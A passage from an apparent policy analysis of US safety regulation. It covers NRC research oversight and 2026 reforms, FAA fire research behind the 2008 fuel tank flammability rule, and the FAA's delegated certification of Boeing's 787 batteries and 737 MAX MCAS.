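### The committee that reviewed the research

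The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of part-time outside experts that had worried about emergency cooling in the 1960s, has also reviewed the NRC's research. In 1977 Congress told it to report on the programme every year. The committee later reported to the Commission instead of to Congress, most recently every three years. It asked whether each line of work still served a regulatory need, which projects the NRC should finish or drop, and which skills or test facilities the agency was about to lose. For a time it also scored the quality of a few completed projects each year.

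The Commission did not have to follow the committee's advice. But the licensing office judges research mainly by whether it helps with pending applications, and the committee was better placed to ask about the next decade. Many of its members had worked in industry or the national laboratories, so it was not a complete outsider.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. POWER (2026) reports that the order limits decisions on new reactors to 18 months and on licence renewals to 12, and enforces these deadlines by capping the fees the agency can collect. Because the NRC depends on fees, it loses money if it takes longer, whatever the reason for the delay.

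In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation into three business lines, covering new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Each combines licensing with inspection. In April the agency chose Michael Franovich as its new head of research (Collins, 2026, *NRC Selects Matt Pociask as General Counsel, Michael Franovich as Research Director*). Franovich, an engineer, had been at the NRC since 1990 and was then a deputy director in the licensing office. He knows what reviewers need from research, but his appointment may also add to the pressure to favour near-term applications.

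The agency's science has still had some influence. The order told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, and to consider setting fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the NRC concluded that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, and it kept the linear model, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It had reached the same conclusion in a review between 2015 and 2021. But it also gave the White House much of the practical change it sought by proposing to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which rests on that model.

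A 553-page proposal of 1 July would rewrite much of reactor licensing. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, as wanting to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The 1988 rule also removed unnecessary conservatism, after more than a decade of experiments had measured how much there was. It is reasonable to check whether each of the 17 measures in the new package has similar evidence behind it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours nuclear power, complains that outsiders can no longer see how the staff are rewriting the rules. It says the agency's reputation rests partly on having technical staff draft them in the open.

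### Fewer staff and faster reviews

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, found that the NRC had lost about 500 staff, net of new hires, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. In 2024 Congress had given the agency new powers to hire directly, raise pay and award bonuses. Two years later it had used only the bonuses, awarding $335,000 to 18 people. GAO also criticised repeated delays to a planning tool meant to show which skills the agency lacks.

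In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 people and hired 59 in the previous 16 months. According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he said that many of those leaving were among its most experienced staff and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut another 196 full-time posts. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) gives the total request as $892.3 million, about 8% less than the 2026 budget.

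An opinion piece that Freedom Bunker reposted in October argues that the agency is coping. Citing the GAO report, it says that headcount fell from 2,957 to 2,477, that the NRC dismissed only four people, and that most of those GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews. It adds that the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor design, in 14 months, compared with an estimate of 36 under the old, larger staff. It also says the agency grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 for a wave of applications that mostly came to nothing. POWER similarly reports that the construction permit review for TerraPower, another reactor developer, took 18 months instead of the planned 27.

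These gains in speed are real, and some of the old process was probably waste. However, the BWRX-300 comparison is with an estimate, and review time doesn't measure what the reviewers missed. GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether streamlining had made up for the departures. Half of the outside parties it interviewed had hired former NRC staff, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence than it first appears. Losing senior people also harms confirmatory research more than the headcount suggests, because it takes years to learn when to distrust TRACE's results.

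Other cuts affect the weak points that Davis-Besse exposed. Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026) describes an internal document that proposed cutting yearly inspection hours by 40%, although the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. The 2027 budget would also cut funding for the Office of the Inspector General, which investigated the Davis-Besse decision, by 24.2%.

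### Borrowed evidence

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support commercial licence applications with data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the Defense Department. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. In November the agency added voluntary guidance for designs that either department has authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

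Nieh had explained the reasoning to senators in May, saying that if an Energy Department project tests a fuel, "the NRC is not going to recreate that". According to FedScoop, he did not directly answer when they asked how the agency would judge whether such data were valid. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected to the rule, and some commenters feared that classified data could put parts of a safety case beyond civilian scrutiny. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that the rule delegated none of its functions, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports.

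Reusing good data is sensible, and the NRC has always relied on experiments in the department's laboratories. But when the NRC pays for a test, its staff can choose the conditions most likely to expose the design's weaknesses, whereas a demonstration project has to show that a reactor works. An agency with strong codes and experienced staff could spot what such a project left out, so the rule will be safer if the NRC keeps up its own confirmatory research than if it treats the borrowed data as a substitute.

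### The November 2026 rule on the advisory committee

Executive Order 14300 also told the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. The agency published a direct final rule to do this on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the rule ends the committee's three-yearly reviews of safety research, the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee, and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular study.

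In an investment newsletter, Gayed (*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026) argues that the committee had become a second regulator, checking work that full-time staff had already finished. He may be right about routine licence renewals. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission of advising on new technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

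The argument about duplication is weaker for the research reviews, because no other outside body regularly examined the whole programme. The NRC estimates that ending them saves 73,100 hours of work, but the entire rule saves at most about $390,000 a year, or roughly 0.04% of the agency's budget request. An outside opinion on what the agency should study is worth that small cost, especially when the agency is losing senior staff who might otherwise have advised on it.

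The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December. The agency chose this procedure, a direct final rule, because it considers the change uncontroversial. The comment period was still open on 1 December, when Gayed wrote. In January 2026 the NRC confirmed most of an earlier direct final rule but withdrew part of it (NRC 2026). Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026) identifies the withdrawn part as a plan to let the requirements on aircraft impacts expire.

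Objections might only delay the change to the committee. The NRC published an identical proposed rule on the same day, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains that the agency can fall back on it if it has to withdraw the direct version. Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has also passed a bill to change the committee's role. The Senate had not acted on it by November. If it becomes law, a later Commission might have to ask Congress to restore the old arrangement.

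## FAA fire research and the rule on exploding fuel tanks

The NRC buys most of its experiments from Department of Energy laboratories, but the FAA has its own laboratory site, the William J. Hughes Technical Center near Atlantic City, New Jersey. Engineers there have burned aircraft cabins, cargo holds and insulation for decades. After a Boeing 747 exploded in 1996, they built a device that keeps fuel tanks from exploding, within a few years of an advisory panel's telling the FAA that no such device was practical.

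### The Technical Center

The site became the FAA's technical arm in December 1958, when the agency was new. Atlantic City suited flight testing because it lay between the crowded airspace around New York and the empty airspace over the Atlantic (FAA 2022). The site now has more than 5,000 acres, about 250 buildings and a workforce of roughly 4,500, according to the FAA's *About the Technical Center*. Most of these people work on air traffic control.

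The FAA's fire research programme is small. According to the agency's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, it received $8.75 million in 2025 and $6.65 million in 2026, and the administration requested $6.55 million and 19 staff for 2027. The 2026 cut fell mostly on testing, since spending on everything except salaries halved between 2025 and 2026. In *R,E&D Budget Status*, Blackwell (2024) told the FAA's research advisers that the programme had received $7.1 million in each of the three years before 2025. The 2027 request would also cut the agency's total research account from $290 million to $165 million.

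The research money comes from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which Congress fills mainly with taxes on air tickets and fuel. Manufacturers therefore do not pay for the fire tests the way reactor owners pay for the NRC's research.

The fire researchers also work outside the offices that approve aircraft. An FAA organisation chart from April 2026 placed the Center under NextGen, the air traffic modernisation office, and the Aircraft Certification Service under a separate safety branch. The agency was reorganising at the time, and NextGen gets no operating money in the 2027 budget, so the Center's position may have changed. Because of the separation, a fire researcher's manager has no deadline for approving a new aircraft. But a board of executives from the offices that sponsor research sets the priorities, and the staff who write rules can ignore the results.

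### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Trans World Airlines 747 exploded shortly after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank, a large tank inside the fuselage between the wings. The tank was nearly empty, and while the aircraft waited on the ground, air-conditioning units underneath had warmed the remaining fuel, about 50 gallons, until the space above it filled with flammable vapour. The investigators never established what ignited the vapour, but they thought a short circuit was the most likely cause.

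Designers had always dealt with this danger by keeping sparks out of the tank. The NTSB counted that approach as a contributing cause, because FAA certification required nothing more. In December 1996 it urged the FAA to require changes that would keep the vapour from becoming explosive, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen or insulating tanks from hot equipment. In the meantime it wanted airlines to take simpler steps, such as loading cool fuel into the centre tank before departure.

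By the FAA's count, fuel tank explosions had damaged or destroyed 18 aircraft since 1960, including the one flying as Flight 800. A Philippine Airlines 737 exploded on the ground in Manila in 1990 and a Thai Airways 737 in Bangkok in 2001, killing nine people in total. In these two cases and Flight 800, the day was warm, the centre tank was empty or nearly empty, and the aircraft was on the ground or had just taken off.

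### The working groups of 1998 and 2001

The FAA took the question to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which manufacturers, airlines, unions and public interest groups advise on new rules. A first working group was given six months and reported in July 1998. It drafted a rule for future aircraft designs, but for existing aircraft it recommended only more study of ventilating the space around hot tanks and of filling the tanks with nitrogen at the airport gate. It also estimated that better protection against sparks would by itself prevent 75% of future explosions.

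A team of industry experts led by an FAA official then estimated the cost of supplying nitrogen at US airports for aircraft with heated centre tanks. The FAA's *Modeling In-Flight Fuel Tank Inerting* gives their estimate as about $800 million over 13 years. This was somewhat less than the 1998 group's estimate, but it excluded the cost of modifying the aircraft.

A second working group spent a year on nitrogen systems and reported in June 2001. Its chairmen came from Boeing and British Airways. The members included trade associations for manufacturers, airlines and oil companies, but also two unions, a group representing the families of crash victims, and the FAA itself. Some 70 people put more than 50,000 hours into the study. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) compared these benefits and costs for the world's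 airliners between 2005 and 2020:

| System | Benefits ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supplied at the gate, heated centre tanks | 0.245 | 10.37 | $42 |
| Onboard equipment used only on the ground, heated centre tanks | 0.219 | 11.60 | $53 |
| Smaller onboard equipment used throughout the flight, heated centre tanks | 0.257 | 9.90 | $39 |
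| Full onboard equipment used throughout the flight, all tanks | 0.441 | 20.78 | $47 |

The benefits were small because the group expected each system to prevent about one explosion in 16 years. It used the earlier estimate that protection against sparks would prevent 75% of explosions, although not all its members agreed on that figure. Their disagreement mattered less than the price of the equipment. Even if spark protection had prevented none, the benefits of nitrogen would have been up to four times higher, and the cheapest system would still have cost nearly ten dollars for each dollar of benefit.

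Nitrogen can also suffocate a worker who climbs into a tank, and it does so without warning. The group forecast 24 to 81 such deaths over the period, compared with 132 lives saved by supplying nitrogen at the gate. It admitted that it lacked the expertise to assess this risk with confidence, and left the deaths out of the cost-benefit table.

The group declined to draft a rule and asked for more research. The FAA recalls in *Fuel Tank Protection* that the group published this advice "under much contention".

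Some of the cost came from the FAA's instructions. The FAA had told the group to treat a tank as safe only if the gas in it was less than 10% oxygen, unless the group could show otherwise. It had also specified that the full onboard system should protect every tank. Protecting every tank looks like poor value on the group's figures. It cost about twice as much as protecting only the heated centre tanks, which held a flammable mixture for 24 to 36% of operating hours, compared with less than 4% for main wing tanks.

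### How nitrogen protects a tank

Jet fuel gives off vapour that burns only when mixed with air in the right proportions. At sea level, airline fuel has to reach about 100°F before a flame will ignite the vapour above it. At altitude the air is thinner, so the same amount of vapour makes a richer mixture and the tank can be flammable at a lower temperature.

Replacing enough of the oxygen in a fuel tank with nitrogen prevents explosions at any temperature. A flame spreads because burning gas heats the gas next to it enough to ignite it, and the extra nitrogen absorbs some of that heat without producing any. Air is 21% oxygen. A spark cannot start an explosion if the oxygen is below a certain percentage, called the limiting oxygen concentration. Engineers call lowering the oxygen below this level "inerting" the tank.

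The amount of nitrogen needed depends heavily on the target. If the incoming gas mixes thoroughly with what is already in the tank, the oxygen percentage C after pumping in n tank volumes is

C = C₀ + (21 − C₀)e⁻ⁿ

where C₀ is the oxygen percentage of the incoming gas. With gas that is 5% oxygen, getting down to 12% takes about 0.83 tank volumes, while getting down to 9% takes about 1.39, or two-thirds more. The Center's engineers tested the assumption of thorough mixing in a laboratory tank with a single vent, and their measurements agreed closely with the calculation.

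Keeping oxygen levels low in a fuel tank is hardest during descent. At 35,000 feet the tank holds only about a quarter as much gas as it does at sea level, so air flows in through the vents as the aircraft comes down. Even a tank filled with pure nitrogen at that altitude would contain roughly 16% oxygen on landing if only outside air came in.

The nitrogen can come from the air. The equipment takes compressed air from the engines, cools and filters it, and blows it through bundles of hollow plastic fibres. Oxygen dissolves into the fibre walls and passes through them faster than nitrogen does, so the gas that reaches the far end is mostly nitrogen. The oxygen-rich waste goes overboard. A slower flow produces purer nitrogen. The US Air Force already used fibres like these on its C-17 transport, but that installation was too heavy and unreliable for airlines.

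### The Center's experiments

*Improvements in Aircraft Fire Safety Derived From FAA Research Over the Last Decade* (2011), a technical note by Constantine Sarkos, who worked at the Center, describes most of the experiments. Sarkos considers the most important one to be the measurement of the limiting oxygen concentration. Engineers filled a simulated tank with flammable jet fuel vapour, set the pressure to match different altitudes, and tried to ignite the mixture with sparks of varying strength and duration. The limit was 12% from sea level to 10,000 feet and rose steadily to 14.5% at 40,000 feet.

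Military aircraft used a limit of 9% oxygen, apparently because they face incendiary bullets and because their designers had added a safety margin. A 12% limit leaves airliners less margin, which is defensible if the threat is a stray spark but less so if it is a bomb. The higher limit allowed much smaller equipment, because nitrogen-enriched air with 11% oxygen can keep a tank below 12% but not below 9%. The same fibres could therefore deliver a large flow of fairly impure gas during descent, when the tank needed it most, and a small flow of purer gas the rest of the time.

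Another set of experiments tested whether each compartment of a 747's centre tank needed its own nitrogen outlet. The engineers tried different arrangements in a model of the tank at 24% of full size. With half of the vent system blocked, a single outlet at the point farthest from the open vent protected all the compartments and used the least gas.

Other experiments ruled out cheaper options. The simplest way to stop residual fuel from giving off vapour would be to drain it, but the Center found that this would work in a 747 only if no more than one or two gallons remained. The researchers thought no airline could achieve that.

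Boeing and the FAA tested nitrogen supplied at the gate on a 737 in five flights and five ground tests. Boeing provided the aircraft and built the pipes in the tank, and the FAA built an instrument that measured oxygen at eight points at once. An empty tank stayed protected until the aircraft began to descend, although some Boeing models would have needed changes to their vents. The industry then concluded that every departure would need a dedicated mechanic to pump in the gas, which made the idea much more expensive.

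So the FAA turned to equipment carried on board. It bought a 747 that could no longer fly, and a team of FAA and industry engineers designed a system for it that would also put out cargo fires. Ivor Thomas, the FAA's chief scientist for fuel systems, proposed a simpler system that ran throughout the flight and switched between the small and large flows. It had few moving parts, weighed about 160 pounds and would cost $150,000 to $200,000 for a 747.

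Airbus flew the equipment in the cargo hold of an A320, with fewer fibre modules than the 747 version so that the FAA could learn how small the system could be. Oxygen readings at all eight points in the tank were nearly identical. They fell through the climb and cruise, rose in the descent, and stayed below 12%. The Center could study the same flights more cheaply on the ground with a plywood scale model of the A320 tank.

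NASA's 747, which normally carried the space shuttle, was a harder test because its centre tank has six compartments. Oxygen levels differed between compartments, but broadly matched the engineers' predictions. The engineers also measured fuel vapour in the centre tank and one wing tank during flight, which they believed nobody had done before. The centre tank was more flammable than the wing tank. This supported leaving the wing tanks as they were, which would avoid much of the cost of the all-tank system that the 2001 group had priced.

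### The 2008 rule

The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and made it final on 21 July 2008. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) limits the share of time a tank may be flammable, to 3% on average for most new designs. It lets manufacturers choose the method and does not require nitrogen. They can also fit something that stops an ignition from becoming an explosion, such as foam inside the tank. Manufacturers had to develop modifications for existing models with high-risk tanks, and airlines had until 2017 to install them. The FAA expected the rule to affect about 2,700 existing aircraft and 2,300 new ones.

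The FAA also said it no longer trusted spark prevention alone. In 2001 it had ordered manufacturers to search their fuel systems for possible ignition sources, but it kept learning of ones the search had missed. One was a loose screw in an Airbus fuel pump. Another was an open hole between a Boeing 777's centre tank and the bay that houses its hot brakes; the plane had flown that way for more than 30 days. In 2006 a 727's wing tank exploded on the ground in Bangalore, after mechanics had fitted sleeves meant to prevent sparks. According to early information, the sleeves had worn out too soon.

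These cases cast doubt on the 75% estimate but did not make the benefits large. The FAA forecast that without action four US aircraft would explode over the following 35 years, and that this rule would prevent one or two of them from exploding. It valued the loss of a full 747 at $1.2 billion or more. If one such loss is equally likely in any of the 35 years, and future losses are discounted at 7% a year as the 2001 group did, preventing it has a present value of about $440 million, and preventing two about $890 million.

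Even at the price of the 747 prototype, equipment for all 5,000 aircraft would cost at most $1 billion, before installation, fuel and maintenance. These estimates are rough, and they cover only the US fleet and a longer period than the 2001 study did. Even so, the gap between costs and benefits, once about forty to one, had narrowed so much that a reasonable case could almost be made for either side.

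The FAA's case rested partly on the arithmetic, but the agency also argued that it should remove catastrophic risks once a practicable solution existed. It worried too that the public might at first mistake a tank explosion for terrorism and stop flying.

Commenters questioned almost every assumption in the proposal. They asked whether the technology was mature, whether the equipment could itself cause sparks or suffocate mechanics, and whether future explosions were as likely as the FAA claimed. They also disputed costs, including how many days an aircraft would be out of service, how much more fuel it would burn because of the extra weight, and how often airlines would have to replace the fibres. The FAA revised several of these figures before it finished the rule.

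### Twelve years

The NTSB had recommended nitrogen within five months of the accident, but the FAA did not require a solution until 2008. Airlines then had nine more years to finish the work, so an unmodified aircraft could legally carry passengers two decades after Flight 800. If the rule prevents one or two explosions in 35 years, as the FAA forecast, each five years of delay carries an expected loss of roughly one-seventh to two-sevenths of an airliner.

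Some of the delay is easy to defend. In 2001 the only nitrogen systems the FAA could have mandated cost around $10 billion or more and might have suffocated dozens of workers. The FAA did act on ignition sources that year, and it told designers of new aircraft to reduce flammability. A nitrogen mandate written in 1998 might well have committed airlines to pumping nitrogen into fuel tanks at the gate.

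The FAA could have moved faster at two points. It gave the 2001 group a 10% oxygen limit when it had too few measurements of its own to support a higher one, and it made many of those measurements only after the group had started. If the Center had run those tests in the late 1990s, the group could have priced smaller equipment. Later, research was no longer the obstacle once the A320 and 747 flights had shown that the prototype worked, but the agency still took more than a year to propose a rule and nearly three more to finish it.

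### Fire tests on cabin insulation

The Center's work on insulation moved faster. Blankets of fibreglass wrapped in plastic film line an airliner's whole fuselage. In September 1998 a Swissair MD-11 caught fire above the cockpit and cabin ceiling and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing 229 people. Its blankets were wrapped in metal-coated polyester film. The FAA's required test, which held a small flame to a hanging strip of material, had given inconsistent results between laboratories and barely distinguished good films from bad.

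Researchers at the Center exposed different blankets to electrical arcs at 115 and 208 volts. The metal-coated polyester ignited every time and the flames spread widely, while two other films did not ignite. In May 2000, less than two years after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to replace this polyester film on more than 700 aircraft. The agency also replaced the old test with one in which the material is heated from above and fails if flames spread more than two inches.

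A related project studied fires outside the aircraft after a crash. Burning fuel quickly melts an aluminium fuselage, but better insulation behind the metal can delay the flames. The Center adjusted its seat-cushion test burner until it burned through insulation in about the same time as full-scale fires did. Because past evacuations had rarely taken more than five minutes and the fuselage itself takes time to melt, the FAA required insulation to resist the flames for four minutes. Several existing materials passed the test, including a thin ceramic layer, so manufacturers didn't need to develop new ones.

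The burn-through rule applied only to aircraft built after 2 September 2009, so the older fleet did not have to change. Airlines replaced the film quickly, partly because they could buy a known substitute, whereas the FAA first had to help create a fix for fuel tanks.

### Whether the research let the FAA overrule the panel

In 2001 an industry panel told the FAA that nitrogen was impractical. There is much truth in the simple account that the FAA's laboratory then proved the panel wrong and the agency imposed the rule. The key design came from an FAA scientist, FAA staff measured the oxygen limit, and the agency first installed the equipment on a grounded 747 that it owned. Without that work, it would have had to rely on the panel's cost estimates. Sarkos credits the FAA's research with making the rule possible. He was writing about his own employer's work, but the dates support his claim.

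But the panel was less of an opponent than this account makes it seem. The FAA belonged to it, supplied some of its data and set its terms of reference. The panel also recommended research into lighter onboard systems and better fibres, which is roughly what followed. Its judgement was explicitly about the technology of 2001, so the later success does not show that it was wrong or biased. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a deliberate move away from the public interest, which would be hard to find in the panel's report.

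The FAA also depended on firms for much of the evidence. Boeing lent the 737, Airbus flew the A320, and Thomas's design drew on what the joint committees had learned. The FAA credits its work with industry for making nitrogen systems "vastly cheaper than originally thought". The agency could have bought more aircraft, as it did with the 747, but it could hardly have learned how the equipment worked in an airworthy A320 without help from someone who operated one. The Center later tested the composite fuselage of the Boeing 787, whose certification relied heavily on findings by Boeing's own employees.

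In this case, cooperation does not seem to have weakened the result. The manufacturers could see the measurements for themselves, which probably made the measurements harder to dispute. Boeing began fitting new aircraft with a system based on the FAA's design before the final rule came out, and planned to do so whatever the FAA decided.

The rule was still needed, because without it airlines could have switched the equipment off. It also required them to modify aircraft they already owned, which Boeing's decision did not. If the FAA overruled anyone, it was mainly the airlines, and by then it could tell them what the equipment weighed and show that it worked in flight.

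## Boeing 787 and 737 MAX: certification that relied on the manufacturer

The FAA's certification staff, who are separate from the Technical Center, leave most individual findings to the manufacturer's employees, an arrangement called delegation. The FAA certified the Boeing 787 and 737 MAX this way, and both had serious problems within two years of entering service. Batteries failed on two 787s in January 2013, and two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had researched a weak point of each design, but the research seems to have had little effect on certification.

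### Findings by Boeing's employees

Since 2005 the FAA has delegated certification work to large manufacturers mainly through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA authorises the company, which sets up a unit of employees to act on the agency's behalf. The Boeing employees who do this work used to report to FAA engineers, but under the ODA they report to Boeing managers.

For a new model, Boeing writes certification plans that list the rules the design must meet and propose a test or analysis for each. The FAA decides which plans and findings to handle itself. For the rest, a member of the Boeing unit examines the data and signs a form stating that the design complies. FAA staff audit the unit's work. Members of the unit can also issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery.

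The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could concentrate on novel or safety-critical ones. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), designees in many cases perform more than 90% of the certification work.

There are good reasons to delegate. The manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities and were led by a former chairman of the NTSB. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), noted that US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The members thought that extensive delegation does not in itself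 compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

The FAA had few people to oversee Boeing's certification work. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 staff, though not all of them signed findings. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each of the five Boeing models it covered, and some of those staff were new to the work.

Boeing's procedures also discouraged members of the unit from taking problems to the FAA. They had to try to settle them inside the company first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an accepted way of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the designees reported "undue pressure". A later federal audit, quoted by World of Aviation, confirmed cases in which the same engineer worked on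 a design and then approved it for the FAA.

### The 787's batteries

The FAA's existing rules did not anticipate the 787's large lithium-ion batteries, so in 2007 the agency issued extra requirements for them, called special conditions. One required the design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in a battery's temperature or pressure. Boeing had to show that the design met these conditions.

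Boeing assumed that only overcharging could start a fire. The battery's manufacturer had driven a nail into one cell to study short circuits. The cell gave off smoke, but the failure did not spread to neighbouring cells. Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to land in Japan. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing had correctly estimated how often such events would happen, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the 787 for about three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a metal box that could contain a fire.

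In the Boston battery, a short circuit in one cell spread to the others. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to design for the worst effects of such a short circuit, and that the FAA had failed to notice.

The Technical Center had been burning lithium batteries for years by then. Its tests of small cells boxed as cargo, published in 2004 and 2006, showed that a small fire could set off a whole box of lithium-metal cells, because each burning cell ignited the next. The government banned bulk shipments of those cells on passenger aircraft in 2004, so the research clearly reached the officials who write cargo rules.

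The Center's research seems to have had much less influence on the 787. Its researchers had watched fires spread from cell to cell and would have had reason to question a single nail test, although they had not tested Boeing's design, and small cells in cardboard boxes are a poor model of a large battery with its own electronics. In 2008 RTCA, an aviation standards body, published more demanding tests for lithium batteries on aircraft, and the FAA did not make Boeing repeat its work to meet them. In 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene panels of independent experts early in the certification of new technology.

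### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was an update of a model the FAA first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward than before. At steep angles, these engines tended to push the nose up. The rules require that the control column take progressively more force to pull as the nose rises, and the MAX did not always meet this requirement. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

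The first version of MCAS worked only in sharp turns at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the condition that MCAS sense unusually strong acceleration before acting, because ordinary low-speed flight doesn't produce it. MCAS now depended on one sensor, a vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two such vanes, but the software did not compare them.

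If the vane gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing relied on the pilots to stop it and assumed they would respond within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then, but a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also start again after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing rated a false activation as "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres but only "major" in normal flight. A hazardous failure must happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing's analysis assumed that the aircraft had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the relevant part of its flight range, so the limit for the system itself rose to one failure in 10,000 flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not the industry's usual method, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant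 for choosing flight tests.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty vane set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. The captain's log entry did not mention switching off the motor. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

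The FAA responded on 7 November with an order on how pilots should handle a stabiliser that moves by itself. By December its own analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged the risk over a few months acceptable and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated four times on readings from a faulty vane. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

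Maintenance and training may have played a part, particularly at Lion Air. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the Lion Air first officer had more than 4,200.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an older function called speed trim, to avoid closer certification review and extra pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed with the plan.

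The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to show that MCAS now worked at low speed. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, many of them revised from the previous 737. An FAA engineer who read them would not have learned the key details, including which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which came too late to influence the design.

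Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that judged training needs did not fully understand the system. Boeing had simulator data showing that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Boeing was not legally required to share this data with the FAA and did not. In 2016, a Boeing designee raised concerns inside the company about faulty vanes and repeated activation but did not report them to the FAA.

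In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The inspector general also concluded that the ODA did not give Boeing's designees enough independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to combine certification work with oversight.

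The House committee's Democratic majority staff went further and blamed "regulatory capture". Some of their evidence supports that. FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of those in aircraft certification thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Repeated decisions in favour of a company that pushed for them come fairly close to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

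MCAS is a weaker example of capture, because FAA officials mostly lacked the facts they needed to judge the system. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA's dependence on Boeing for information made the deception easier, and the agency lost a chance to discover it when it chose to delegate review of the MCAS documents.

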